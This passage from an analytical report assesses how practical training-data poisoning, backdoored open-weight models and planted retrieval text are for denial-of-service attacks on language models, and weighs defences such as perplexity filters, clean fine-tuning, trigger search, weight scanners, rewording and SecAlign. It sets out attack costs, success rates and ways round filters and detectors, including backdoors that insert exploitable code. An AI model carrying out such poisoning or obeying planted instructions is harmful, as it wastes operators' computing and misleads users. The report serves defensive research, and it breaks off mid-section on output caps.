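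The researchers estimated how often an attack would succeed without editing Wikipedia. To find out how long bad edits survive, they examined 18 months of edits up to June 2022, and found that about 32% of the edits that were later reverted had lasted more than an hour. For each article, they combined the risk that an edit would come too late for the snapshot with the risk that an editor would remove it before the snapshot. With the best timing, at least 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the English snapshot. This estimate is conservative because it counts an edit as too late whenever the copying program might have missed it. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The median success rate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

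The 6.5% that Carlini and colleagues report as a share of Wikipedia makes more sense as a success rate. An attacker who edited every article once, at the right moment, would get 6.5% of those edits into the snapshot. Nobody could edit millions of articles in a day, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that editing limits and bans would keep a real attacker's share of Wikipedia well below 6.5%.

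An attacker who wants a model to produce gibberish after a trigger may not need a large share anyway. If 250 documents are enough, as the pre-training experiments suggest for models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker would need about

250 / 0.065 ≈ 3,850 well-timed edits

or fewer, if they retried the edits that failed. That is feasible for a determined group with many accounts, but it would be conspicuous. The survival times also cover every kind of bad edit, and a bot can recognise random characters far more easily than a subtle falsehood, so gibberish would probably disappear sooner than average. And the poison would be in only one of the year's 24 snapshots. The developer would have to pick that one, or the attacker would have to repeat the whole operation every few weeks.

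### From the snapshot to the training data

In their pre-training experiments, Zhang and colleagues mostly poisoned 0.1% of the data, and they used the Wikipedia estimate to argue that an attacker could manage this. They put Wikipedia's share of OLMo's training data at 4.3%. (OLMo is the open model whose code and text collection they used.) The largest share that an attacker could poison through Wikipedia alone would then be

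6.5% × 4.3% ≈ 0.28%

which they print as 0.27%.

The 4.3% figure looks much too high. The text collection, Dolma, contains about three trillion tokens, so 4.3% of it would be 129 billion tokens, but all of English Wikipedia is only a few billion. The percentage may be a misreading of Dolma's documentation, which lists about 4.3 billion tokens for Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together. If so, Wikipedia makes up about 0.14% of the collection, and the ceiling falls to about 0.009%. That is too little for the 0.1% attacks but still nine times the smallest share that clearly produced gibberish after post-training. Copies of Wikipedia articles elsewhere on the web could raise the ceiling somewhat.

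Poisoned text that a developer collects must also get past the developer's filters. Zhang and colleagues concede that a filter based on perplexity may catch gibberish, but poison in ordinary English, such as false claims about a product, would probably pass. Poison in a trusted source may also face fewer checks than the same text on an unknown website. OLMo's developers, for example, didn't filter Wikipedia articles for toxicity.

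Anand (2026) writes in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that a few hundred files can easily evade detection because training data is so large and varied. This is a good argument against relying on human reviewers, who can read only a tiny sample, but a weaker one against relying on an automatic filter, which can score every document.

An attacker can avoid Wikipedia's editors by using their own website or taking over one that a dataset already includes. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. When a domain on the list expires, its next owner controls what later developers download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. This applies less directly to language models, because text datasets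 such as Common Crawl store the pages themselves, so a new owner can influence only later crawls.

They also looked for signs that anyone had already done this. In one collection, they found a single domain that had both changed hands and begun to serve different images, but it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found no malicious cases in a sample of domains from a second, much larger collection either.

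An attacker would have to wait, perhaps for many months, until a developer trained and released a model, and might never learn which models had used the poisoned text. They also couldn't aim the damage at one company, since rivals train on much of the same web, so the attack better suits someone who opposes the whole industry than someone with a particular target. It would require little more than time from the attacker, but the developer would have to pay for finding the fault and perhaps for retraining.

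### Poisoning through a fine-tuning service

Gao and colleagues imagined that someone using their one-example attack would release the poisoned model through the GPT Store, OpenAI's directory of customised versions of ChatGPT. The store doesn't seem to have allowed this. People make a custom GPT by adding instructions, files and connections to outside services to a model that OpenAI supplies, and fine-tuned models run through a separate interface for software developers.

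The attacker could instead build an application on the poisoned model and attract users to it, but OpenAI would bill the attacker for the wasted tokens. If output costs $10 per million tokens, each 16,384-token answer adds about 16 cents to the bill. OpenAI loses some capacity, but the attacker pays for it, and OpenAI knows which account is responsible.

The attack is more plausible when the victim does the fine-tuning. A company might download a public dataset, buy examples from a contractor or train on its customers' conversations, and an outsider could slip poisoned examples into any of these. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies are more attractive targets than the big chatbots, because they often rely on narrower datasets with fewer security checks. The article names no incident, but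 its reasoning fits the experiments, in which a few dozen poisoned examples were often enough for the attack to work.

An attacker who can only contribute data would have less power than the strongest P-DoS results suggest, because they can't change the training loss. Poisoned data alone could still produce answers long enough to be expensive if the trigger came up often.

A contractor with a grudge, or one working for a competitor, could damage a particular company in this way, which an attacker on the open web can hardly do. The company would pay for the extra computing and a new round of fine-tuning. But the contractor would also take a greater risk, because a company usually knows who supplied its data.

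### Tampered models on public hubs

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security software company Semgrep, showed how little it costs to poison a model that anyone can download. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, she first tested whether fine-tuning could make a model switch JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. When that worked, she trained a backdoor into it. Ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model write code that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100.

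She wanted a model that kept working and wrote dangerous code, so she wasn't attacking availability. Digital Trends stresses that a compromised model can do harm without any visible malfunction. The experiment is still relevant to denial of service because it confirms that a model publisher can afford to poison a model. She found that larger models were easier to compromise, but the press reports don't describe her tests in enough detail to show how widely that finding applies or how reliable the backdoor was.

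AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a second demonstration with a similar aim. A researcher planted a backdoor in five open models with different designs, using a small add-on to the weights instead of retraining the whole model. When asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, the models inserted the planted code every time. They behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried.

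Distributing a poisoned model is harder than training one. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a hostile response to the Semgrep work, points out that a tampered model is a new file with a new hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents). Anyone who requires the original release's hash won't load the tampered version. The response adds that digital signatures and control over who may publish under a given name solved this problem years ago.

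That is right about impostors, but many people deliberately download versions that strangers have fine-tuned, because these are better at some task or run on cheaper hardware. A valid signature on such a model proves who published it but doesn't show what the publisher trained it to do. Paxton-Fear makes much the same point in Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*, which quotes her in Bulgarian. She asks whether people can trust open models that others have fine-tuned and advertise online as a way to reduce AI costs.

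An attacker who has persuaded people to run a tampered model usually has better uses for it than making it hang. Code that gives the attacker access to a victim's machine is worth money and may go unnoticed for months. Endless output attracts attention the first time it happens, and the victim can switch to another model the same day. Denial of service is more useful to an attacker who needs an outage at a particular moment, for example to disable a monitoring system during a break-in or to demand money. These uses are plausible, but the published experiments don't test them.

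Whoever runs the poisoned model pays for the computing the attack uses and suffers the loss of service. The publisher pays to train the model only once, however many people download it.

### Planted text in systems already running

Text planted in a web page, a review or a shared file takes effect as soon as a system reads it. The attacker can choose a target, check whether the attack works and try again if it doesn't. They need no special access, and the application's operator pays for the wasted tokens or gets no answer. Planting text this way is the most practical method for most of the motives behind denial of service.

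A business can gain when an assistant fails to answer, like the hotel owner whose planted review hides complaints about noise. A company can also increase the running costs of a competitor's assistant by putting a decoy puzzle on a page that the assistant retrieves. Both attackers would have to get around the limits found in the experiments, such as the failure of blocker documents when the user rephrases the question.

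Site owners are unusual among attackers because they carry out the attack on their own sites. They may object to AI companies using their work without payment, or want less automated traffic. Aphyr, for example, could add Claude's test string to his own blog without breaking into anything, though he depended on Anthropic to keep the string working. One drawback for owners is that readers who use an assistant to summarise or translate a page lose access along with the scrapers.

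### The poisoning campaigns of 2026

Several groups now openly try to poison training data. The most ambitious is Poison Fountain, which started in early January 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that it gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links are meant to lead the programs that collect training data to what the organisers call "a practically endless stream" of poisoned text, which is computer code with logic errors and other bugs.

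The organisers say that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that they "want to inflict damage" on it in response. A single source told The Register, the technology site that first reported the project, that its members work for major US AI companies. Landymore notes that nobody yet knew how many sites would take part, or whether AI companies could easily remove the material.

Poison Fountain's faulty code has no trigger, so its share of the training data probably matters more than the number of documents. If a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens, even 0.1% of that is 15 billion tokens, or 15 million pages of 1,000 tokens each. A campaign that generates endless new text can produce that much, but it is much harder to get crawlers to collect it all and to get it past developers' filters for duplicates and low-quality text. Even a successful attack would not necessarily deny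 service, because a model that has learned from bad code still answers promptly, though its answers are more likely to contain bugs.

Other campaigns spread false statements. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that r/poison, a Reddit group created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August. It says such groups once caused the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Wilkowski's *AI poisoning* (2026) reports that, as late as February, Google's AI Overviews described a cat named Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, who wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese.

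Both examples show that planted text can reach a large audience, but they're poor evidence of training-data poisoning. AI search summaries draw on pages the search engine has just found, so the models probably read the false claims while answering rather than learning them during training. If so, this was context poisoning, and it damaged integrity rather than availability, because users still got answers quickly but the answers were wrong.

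Some critics of the campaigns share their grievances. Wilkowski accepts that people can manipulate models by poisoning data, but doubts that this counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made text online. TechRadar sympathises with artists and authors, but warns that adding false information worsens the problem that critics of AI complain about. It also notes that AI companies filter and review their data, so a commercial model is much harder to poison than a misleading paragraph on Wikipedia would suggest.

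### Would anyone know?

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. The reports on the 2026 campaigns don't name a model that became slower, less available or measurably worse as a result. This lack of reported harm is more informative for some kinds of attack than for others.

A backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves no sign in ordinary use, so some models could already contain one. A developer that found poison in its training data would have little reason to announce it, and might remove it without learning whether it would have worked. Slight damage from faulty code would be hard to distinguish from the other reasons one model is worse than another.

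An active denial-of-service attack is easier to notice. If a phrase made a popular chatbot produce gibberish, users would post the phrase within hours, as they did with the string that stopped Claude. The lack of such reports is fairly good evidence that nobody has used a training-data backdoor to disrupt a major public service. It is much weaker evidence for private systems, where a company might blame an endless answer on a bad update and replace the model without investigating further.

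## Which defences work on training data and trained models?

Developers can filter poisoned examples out of the training data, try to train a backdoor away, or check the trained model for one. Filtering should work well against examples that look strange, such as random characters, but poorly against fluent padding. Further training on clean data weakens some backdoors, but slowly. Several detectors have good published results, but researchers have mostly tested them on other backdoors, such as ones that make a model obey harmful requests. It's unclear how well they would detect one that makes a model generate text endlessly.

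### Filtering text before pre-training

A developer can start by checking where the text comes from. They could counter the snapshot attack on Wikipedia by comparing the snapshot with one from a few weeks later and dropping any passage that has disappeared. This would remove much of the poison, along with some legitimate text that editors had rewritten. It wouldn't help against a website that the attacker owns, because nobody would revert the attacker's changes there.

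Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical documents. It would catch the copies if an attacker posted the same page 250 times, but it would not catch the gibberish documents used by Souly and colleagues. Those documents shared only the trigger, which is too short to be detected by a filter that compares whole documents.

A perplexity filter has a better chance. It uses a small language model to score how improbable each document is, and discards those that score too high. If the gibberish consists of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 200,000, the scoring model can do no better than give each one a probability of about 1/200,000, so the perplexity is about 200,000. Ordinary prose might score 10 or 20. Padded reasoning doesn't score high, because a language model wrote it by choosing probable words, and it may even score lower than human writing. Endless repetition scores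 lower still, because each copy makes the next more predictable, so the filter also needs a lower limit to catch it.

An attacker could hide gibberish from a filter that scores whole documents by putting it in a long page of ordinary text. If 400 of a page's 20,000 tokens are random and the rest have a perplexity of 10, the whole page scores only about 12. Scoring the page in short stretches would reveal the random part. Souly and colleagues didn't test pages like this, and roughly nine-tenths of the tokens in their documents were gibberish.

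The filter doesn't have to catch everything. In their experiments 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, so a filter that removed 60% of 250 documents would probably have stopped the attack. The attacker can respond by planting more. If the filter catches a share r of the poison, the attacker needs about

250 / (1 − r)

documents, which is 2,500 at r = 90% and 25,000 at r = 99%. At the 6.5% success rate estimated for Wikipedia edits, a filter that catches 99% raises the number of well-timed edits from about 3,850 to about 385,000, which is hardly feasible.

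These are calculations rather than measurements, and Zhang and colleagues didn't run a filter on their gibberish documents either. They warn that a determined attacker could probably get around any fixed list of filters, and that filters also delete good text. A strict perplexity limit would probably remove some code, tables and writing in less common languages.

Some poison looks like ordinary text, such as the manuals and forum answers that Hu and colleagues used, so a filter that looks for unusual text would miss it. Souly and colleagues also point to a 2025 method by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model to respond to prompts that never appear in the training data, so a developer who searched that data for the trigger wouldn't find it.

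### Checking fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a developer to check every example automatically and read the suspicious ones. Three simple checks look for signs of an attack on output length:

- **Missing EOS.** The developer's software looks at the last token of every answer. It can also add EOS itself, which undoes the deletion in P-DoS.
- **Extreme length.** The software lists the longest answers for a person to read. In Bai and colleagues' chat data, a reviewer would have had only about 180 answers of more than 2,000 words to read.
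- **Repetition.** The software compresses each answer. Text that repeats itself shrinks to a tiny fraction of its size.

Each check also flags harmless examples. Training software often cuts off answers that exceed a maximum length, which removes their end-of-sequence (EOS) token. A developer who wants a model to write long reports also needs long answers in the data.

The BadReasoner and BadThink papers do not test these checks, so the table is a judgement based on what the published poison looks like.

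| Poisoned examples | Missing EOS | Extreme length | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-DoS, one long example in ten | Unclear | Caught | Caught |
| P-DoS, EOS deleted and a short pattern added | Caught | Missed | Probably missed, as 5 to 20 tokens are enough |
| BadReasoner | Missed | Probably missed | Missed |
| BadThink, polished padding | Missed | Caught | Caught only by comparing examples |
| BadThink, reasoning repeated many times | Missed | Caught | Caught |
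| AutoPoison refusals | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The checks work better together. If the developer's software adds EOS to every answer, a short pattern teaches the model to stop after a few tokens. An attacker who contributes data then has to supply long answers, which the length check finds. BadThink's padding is fluent, but in the main experiments the same passage opened all 150 poisoned examples, so a search for long passages shared between examples would expose it. An attacker could avoid this by writing a new passage for each example.

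Liu and colleagues, who devised BadThink, tested only whether the attack can be detected from the style of the reasoning. They trained a classifier on six features, including word variety, sentence length and amount of punctuation. It distinguished triggered from normal reasoning with 66.67% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy was 88.89% on the cruder version of the attack, which repeats the real reasoning.

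This is weak evidence that BadThink is hard to detect. Both scores are multiples of 1/9, so the test set may have had as few as nine samples. The classifier also did not use total length, the most obvious difference between triggered and normal responses. On the largest model, a simple length limit would have separated the two almost perfectly.

BadReasoner is a harder case because its examples are only a few hundred tokens longer than normal. A developer would have to look for a phrase that goes with longer reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest searching for short phrases that coincide with unusually long output, but they didn't try it.

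### Training a backdoor away

If poison gets through the filters, more training on clean text may weaken its effect. Souly and colleagues tested this on Pythia with the German backdoor. They poisoned the model in three ways until the backdoor worked almost every time, then trained it on at least 1,700 batches of clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a different rate in each case. One version weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 batches.

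At Pythia's batch size, 1,700 batches contain about 3.6 billion tokens, or 1.2% of the model's original training. A large developer could afford this, but the text has to be clean, and a developer who could reliably pick out that much clean text would have less of a poisoning problem.

In another test, five fully poisoned batches near the end of training were followed by about 1,000 clean ones. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean batches. If the first ten clean batches reduce it by some amount, the next equal reduction takes another 90, and the one after that another 900. Most of the reduction therefore comes early, and removing the backdoor completely may take a very long time.

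Souly and colleagues didn't run either test on the gibberish backdoor. It might fade at a similar rate, since ordinary clean text doesn't contain the trigger for either behaviour. But it survived ordinary post-training in Zhang and colleagues' smaller models, so a developer shouldn't rely on it fading.

Clean fine-tuning worked better on Llama 3.1 8B when all the poison came at the beginning. After about 100,000 harmless examples, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

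The defence test in the BadReasoner paper used far less data. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models on 100 new clean samples, using the same settings as for the poisoning. The models' reasoning still grew clearly longer with the number of triggers, and they conclude that fine-tuning on clean samples is ineffective. Their test supports only the conclusion that 100 samples aren't enough. Even if each of the five passes over the data is counted separately, the models were trained on 500 clean examples, 1/200 of the number Llama needed to lose its backdoor.

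Yi and colleagues also tried telling the models to solve problems as concisely as possible. The table compares output lengths with and without this instruction for two triggers. The figures without it come from the main tests on school word problems.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 458 tokens | 386 tokens | −16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 421 tokens | 388 tokens | −8% |
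| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 417 tokens | 371 tokens | −11% |
| Marco-o1 | 427 tokens | 411 tokens | −4% |
| QwQ-32B | 424 tokens | 396 tokens | −7% |

The instruction clearly failed to stop the attack. Yi and colleagues suggest that the backdoor overrides it, but the instruction hardly affected normal answers either. Without a trigger, the 7-billion-parameter model used 139 tokens with the instruction and 135 without it. These models' normal answers may already have been short, or the models may have followed the instruction poorly.

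Another approach is to cut out the part of the network that holds the backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToxScreen* on models with planted backdoors. Removing half of the attention heads, one type of component, reduced the success rate of a backdoor against refusals from about 21% to 10%, but also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. A backdoor that made answers hostile was harder to remove. With 90% of the network removed, the models did no better than chance on the knowledge test, yet the backdoor worked more often than before.

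Latent adversarial training may do less damage. The developer disturbs the model's internal activity to push it towards unwanted behaviour, and trains it to behave well anyway, without needing to know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted version improved backdoor removal in the models tested. The developer still has to choose in advance which behaviour to train against, such as endless output, gibberish or refusal.

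### Searching for an unknown trigger

A developer can easily test a phrase that already looks suspicious by running the same prompts with and without it and comparing the answers. For P-DoS, a few prompts would be enough, because the phrase can make answers run to the output cap. A single BadReasoner trigger has a much smaller effect, and normal answers also vary, so the developer would have to average over many prompts.

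Without a suspect, the developer has to search. To measure how well this works, Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. The planted behaviours were obeying harmful requests, writing hostile answers, labelling harmful requests as safe, and speaking badly of one person, so the study did not test denial of service.

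The simplest method was to try one token after another. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, added each to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

A real search would do worse, because Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list and tested it at the position used in training. The number of candidates also grows quickly with the length of the trigger. Trying 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts means generating 3.6 million answers, and there are 576 million possible two-token triggers and about 14 trillion three-token ones. The P-DoS trigger was a short phrase, so trying every possibility would be infeasible.

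A search guided by gradients can handle longer strings. At each step, it estimates which token change would make the unwanted answer more likely. Hughes and colleagues tried three versions, which found general jailbreak strings but never the planted trigger. The searches probably failed because an incomplete trigger has very little effect, so the gradients don't show which tokens are missing.

The simple search also had trouble identifying jailbreak triggers. On one Llama model, the median ordinary token already made the model obey 53% of harmful requests, so a high score didn't prove that a token was a trigger. Endless output should be easier to recognise, since healthy models seldom reach their output cap on ordinary questions. The developer could also stop each answer after about a thousand tokens to save computing. But a backdoor like BadReasoner's wouldn't be easier to recognise, because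 it only makes the reasoning somewhat longer.

Some backdoors respond to more than the intended trigger, so a defender searching for the trigger has more inputs that could reveal the backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on various names for one American politician, the names of two other politicians also activated it, up to 97% of the time. Souly and colleagues found that freshly poisoned Pythia models responded somewhat to strings that resembled the trigger. Training on clean data quickly removed those responses, but the backdoor itself faded slowly. A developer who searches after clean training may therefore be less likely to find the remaining backdoor.

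### Scanning the model itself

Other detectors look for traces of the poison instead of trying out triggers. They usually need access to the weights and a small set of clean data, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences. A company that only rents a model therefore usually can't use them.

Microsoft's 2026 scanner, "Trigger in the Haystack", relies on memorisation. A model that has seen the same trigger many times may reproduce it when generating text from an empty prompt. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produce a fixed output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had up to 14 billion parameters.

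The gibberish attack would be a partial test of this idea. Its output is different every time, so the model can't memorise it, but the trigger is the same in all 250 documents. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger isn't a fixed string. It responded to obsessive writing about a fictional series such as *Harry Potter*. Of 512 short texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one wouldn't have triggered it. Comparing the suspect model's internal activity with a second model's made that text stand out.

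*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) instead measures how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and compares the result with a set of clean fine-tuned models. The detector flags any model that scores higher than all of that set. It caught every backdoor in the study, but it also flagged two of six clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After a correction for the size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test. Such errors matter in practice because someone who downloads a stranger's model doesn't know how it was trained.

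The false-positive rates are uncertain because the clean groups are so small. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13 clean models. Even a small false-positive rate matters when few models are poisoned. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 models on a public hub have backdoors, and a scanner catches 88% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag 88 poisoned models and 999 clean ones, so 92% of its alarms would be false. A hub could use such a scanner to select models for closer inspection, but couldn't just delete every model it flagged.

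Detectors can also monitor a model's internal activity to catch a backdoor when it becomes active, without searching for its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports near-perfect results for this on "sleeper agent" models built for research. *LoRAScan* (2026) applies the idea to adapters, the small add-ons that many people use to fine-tune models, and tests it on three planted behaviours, including refusal.

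### Planting harmless backdoors on purpose

Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant their own backdoors to learn how exposed they are. They credit the idea to earlier work from 2023 and 2024. The developer writes several sets of documents, each with its own secret trigger and a harmless response, such as ending the answer with a particular word. One set might have 50 documents and another 5,000. After pre-training and post-training, the developer tries each trigger to see which backdoors survived.

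A developer could plant backdoors in its own training run to find out whether a few hundred documents can affect a finished model of commercial size, which outside researchers can't afford to test. If the developer adds the documents before filtering, it also learns how many get through. Its security team could then test its detectors on the company's own model by looking for the backdoors without knowing the triggers. Bordt and Pawelczyk included two backdoors among the ten experiments in their training run, so testing several at once is at least practical.

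The results would apply only to similar backdoors. Gibberish proved much easier to plant than a working command for an agent, and a harmless closing word might be easier or harder than either. The developer also can't use the test to find out whether anyone else has poisoned the data. The triggers have to stay secret, and the planted response should do no harm if one leaks. Anthropic's test string for refusals was not a backdoor from training, but strangers began using it against Claude once they knew it.

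### Does the defender gain by moving second?

Souly and colleagues argue that publishing their results helps defenders more than attackers, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. They make this argument in a short research ethics statement to justify their own decision to publish, but it has considerable merit.

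An attacker who has planted text in a Wikipedia snapshot can't change it when a better filter appears. The developer can run the new filter over old data, and can also search that data for the source of problems found in the model. If someone reports a phrase that makes a model produce gibberish, the developer can look up every document that contains the phrase, see what else those documents have in common, and use that to find and remove the rest of the batch before training the next model. Having the data also makes it much easier to find an unknown trigger. In the main P-DoS experiments, one phrase appeared in 1% of the examples, so a program that looked for phrases linked to unfinished answers would have had only a few to test.

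The defender's advantage is smaller if they find the poison only after training. Removing 250 documents from a dataset is easy, but pre-training the model again could take months. Further training on clean data is faster, but may leave part of the backdoor in place. Some developers also publish their data-processing code, so an attacker can run poison through the same filters beforehand and plant only what passes.

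The argument fails for a company that downloads somebody else's model, because it has the weights but not the training data, and the model's publisher can study the published detectors before releasing anything. Hughes and colleagues tried this from the attacker's side by training models to keep their internal activity on ordinary prompts close to that of the original model. The backdoor for hostile answers still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that the training ruined. The backdoor against refusals worked only 9% of the time, compared with 39% for ordinary poisoning, and the method needed about twice as much computing. They didn't test whether detectors missed the backdoors, so there is better evidence for the method's drawbacks than for its ability to evade detection.

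## Which defences work on incoming text and running services?

Checks on incoming text catch many planted documents that look odd or contain instructions to the model, but they mostly miss fluent ones. Limits on a running service reduce what an attack costs the operator, though the user whose request triggered it may still get a poor answer or none. These defences matter most to companies that rent a model, because such companies can't inspect its training data or weights.

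### Filtering out strange documents

Optimised blocker documents are easy to recognise because part of each one is a string of unrelated tokens assembled by a search. Shafran and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to compute the perplexity of about 680 blockers and of 250 genuine documents that the system retrieved for the same questions. The blockers averaged 291 and the genuine documents 16. Shafran and colleagues call filtering by perplexity effective but report a score of 0.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. They probably calculated the score in reverse, which would make the true score 0.95.

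The tests covered only the optimised documents. A plain instruction to refuse often jammed more questions than these did, and a perplexity filter would probably let it through because it is ordinary English.

### Rewording questions and documents

Rewording the user's question stops most optimised blockers, even though the system usually still retrieves them. Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write five versions of each question. In all but one setting, the blocker reached the top five results for 59% to 79% of these versions, but it jammed at most 16% of them. The optimisation had tuned the blocker to one exact prompt, so a small change often stopped it from working.

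However, rewording can change what the question means. GPT-4 Turbo translated an English question about why people celebrate Holi into Hindi, and Llama 2 then explained Passover instead. Without any attack, rewording made the system lose an answer in 5% to 14% of cases, depending on the model, and gain one in 6% to 10%. An attacker who knows that a company always uses the same few wordings could also prepare a blocker for each.

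Rewording the blocker itself lowered the jamming rate to under 10%, because it removed or heavily altered the optimised string. Shafran and colleagues consider this defence unrealistic, since the operator would have to reword every document in the database. Rewording only the few documents retrieved for each question would take less work, but it would delay each answer and could introduce errors into good documents.

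Retrieving more documents is simpler but less reliable, since it weakened the attack greatly on Vicuna 7B but only slightly on Llama 2 7B. It also makes every prompt longer.

### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

StruQ and SecAlign fine-tune a model to treat retrieved text as data rather than instructions. StruQ trains the model to give the right response even when the data contains an instruction. SecAlign also trains it to avoid the response the attacker wants. The table shows how often blockers jammed models when the attacker wanted them to say they lacked information.

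| Model | Type of blocker | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Optimised | 60% | 80% | 15% |
| Llama 7B | Instruction | 45% | 60% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Optimised | 35% | 40% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Instruction | 55% | 15% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Optimised | 35% | 50% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Instruction | 70% | 20% | 0% |

StruQ doesn't defeat planted instructions on Llama 7B, although Shafran and colleagues conclude that it defeats them. It also made the optimised blockers more effective in eight of nine comparisons across the three kinds of refusal. StruQ trains models to ignore commands, and these blockers contain none. SecAlign worked much better against both planted instructions and optimised blockers, although it may also make a model ignore legitimate instructions. Each test had only 20 questions, so one question changes the result by 5 percentage points and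 small differences mean little.

### Fluent documents get through

The attack in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* uses documents that place the subject of a question under an invented legal or safety restriction. The model then refuses because answering seems to break its own rules. The documents are written in the style of an encyclopedia or a legal record, contain no strange text or commands, and overlap in perplexity with genuine documents.

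The table shows how often the attack stopped GPT-5.2 from answering questions it could otherwise answer. The test sets were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and the two sets used for the original blockers.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Rewording the question | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Prompt-Guard, which looks for planted instructions | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
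| Dropping documents that don't fit the question | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| Checking each refusal a second time | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| Checking new documents for plausibility | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Running a fake-news classifier on new documents | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

No defence worked well on all three test sets. Dropping irrelevant documents does little because the attacker makes the planted one highly relevant. Checking the refusal a second time also does little, because the planted document contains a convincing reason for it. Some defences slightly raised the attack's success rate, perhaps because they removed genuine documents and kept the planted one. Retrieving more documents didn't help.

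Prompt-Guard did much better against older attacks when it screened documents before they entered the database. With GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions, it reduced the success rate of optimised blockers from 21.5% to 5%. On HotpotQA, it reduced the success rate of an attack that hides a refusal instruction in a safety warning from 87.7% to zero. The fluent documents still succeeded 62.1% of the time on average across nine models and three test sets.

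These tests covered each defence separately, so a combination might do better. The fluent documents' invented details, such as specific files, events and dates, may also be a weakness. Without these details, only 14.8% of the documents passed the plausibility check, and the attack's success rate fell to 11.1%. A defender could check whether the files and events exist, but the paper doesn't test this.

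### Removing hidden puzzles

Kumar and colleagues tested defences against OverThink on the MuSR stories, using both a generic decoy and one matched to the story.

| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 540 | 60% |
| None | Generic | 3,710 | 100% |
| Three guardrails, tested separately | Generic | Same as no defence | Same as no defence |
| Filtering by GPT-4o | Generic | 3,030 | 0% |
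| Filtering by GPT-4o | Matched | 450 | 30% |
| Rewording | Generic | 250 | 50% |
| Rewording | Matched | 820 | 40% |

The guardrails were Llama Guard and two products from Lakera and General Analysis. None flagged the attack, because they are designed to detect jailbreaks and harmful requests, and a mathematics puzzle resembles neither. A guardrail that checked for puzzles unrelated to the surrounding text would be more likely to catch it.

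In filtering, a model is told to keep only the text relevant to the user's question. With the generic decoy, the long reasoning remained and no answer was correct, so GPT-4o seems to have kept the puzzle and dropped the story. With the matched decoy, filtering removed the extra reasoning but halved accuracy. The attacker had tied the puzzle to information needed for the answer, so the filter probably removed both.

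Kumar and colleagues conclude that these defences are largely ineffective, but that seems too harsh for rewording. Rewording cut the reasoning triggered by the generic decoy from 3,710 tokens to 250, less than half the normal amount. Accuracy fell from 60% to 50%, but every accuracy figure is a multiple of 10%, so the test may have used as few as ten questions. Accuracy was 100% under attack without a defence, which also suggests that the results are very noisy. Rewording should be tested on more questions before it is ruled out.

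### Output caps and reasoning budgets

An output cap limits how much an endless answer can cost. If a normal answer takes 500 tokens and the cap is 16,384, an attacked answer can produce at most

16,384 / 500 ≈ 33 times

the normal output. Lowering the cap lowers this limit in proportion. The last column below assumes that a token is about three-quarters of an English word.
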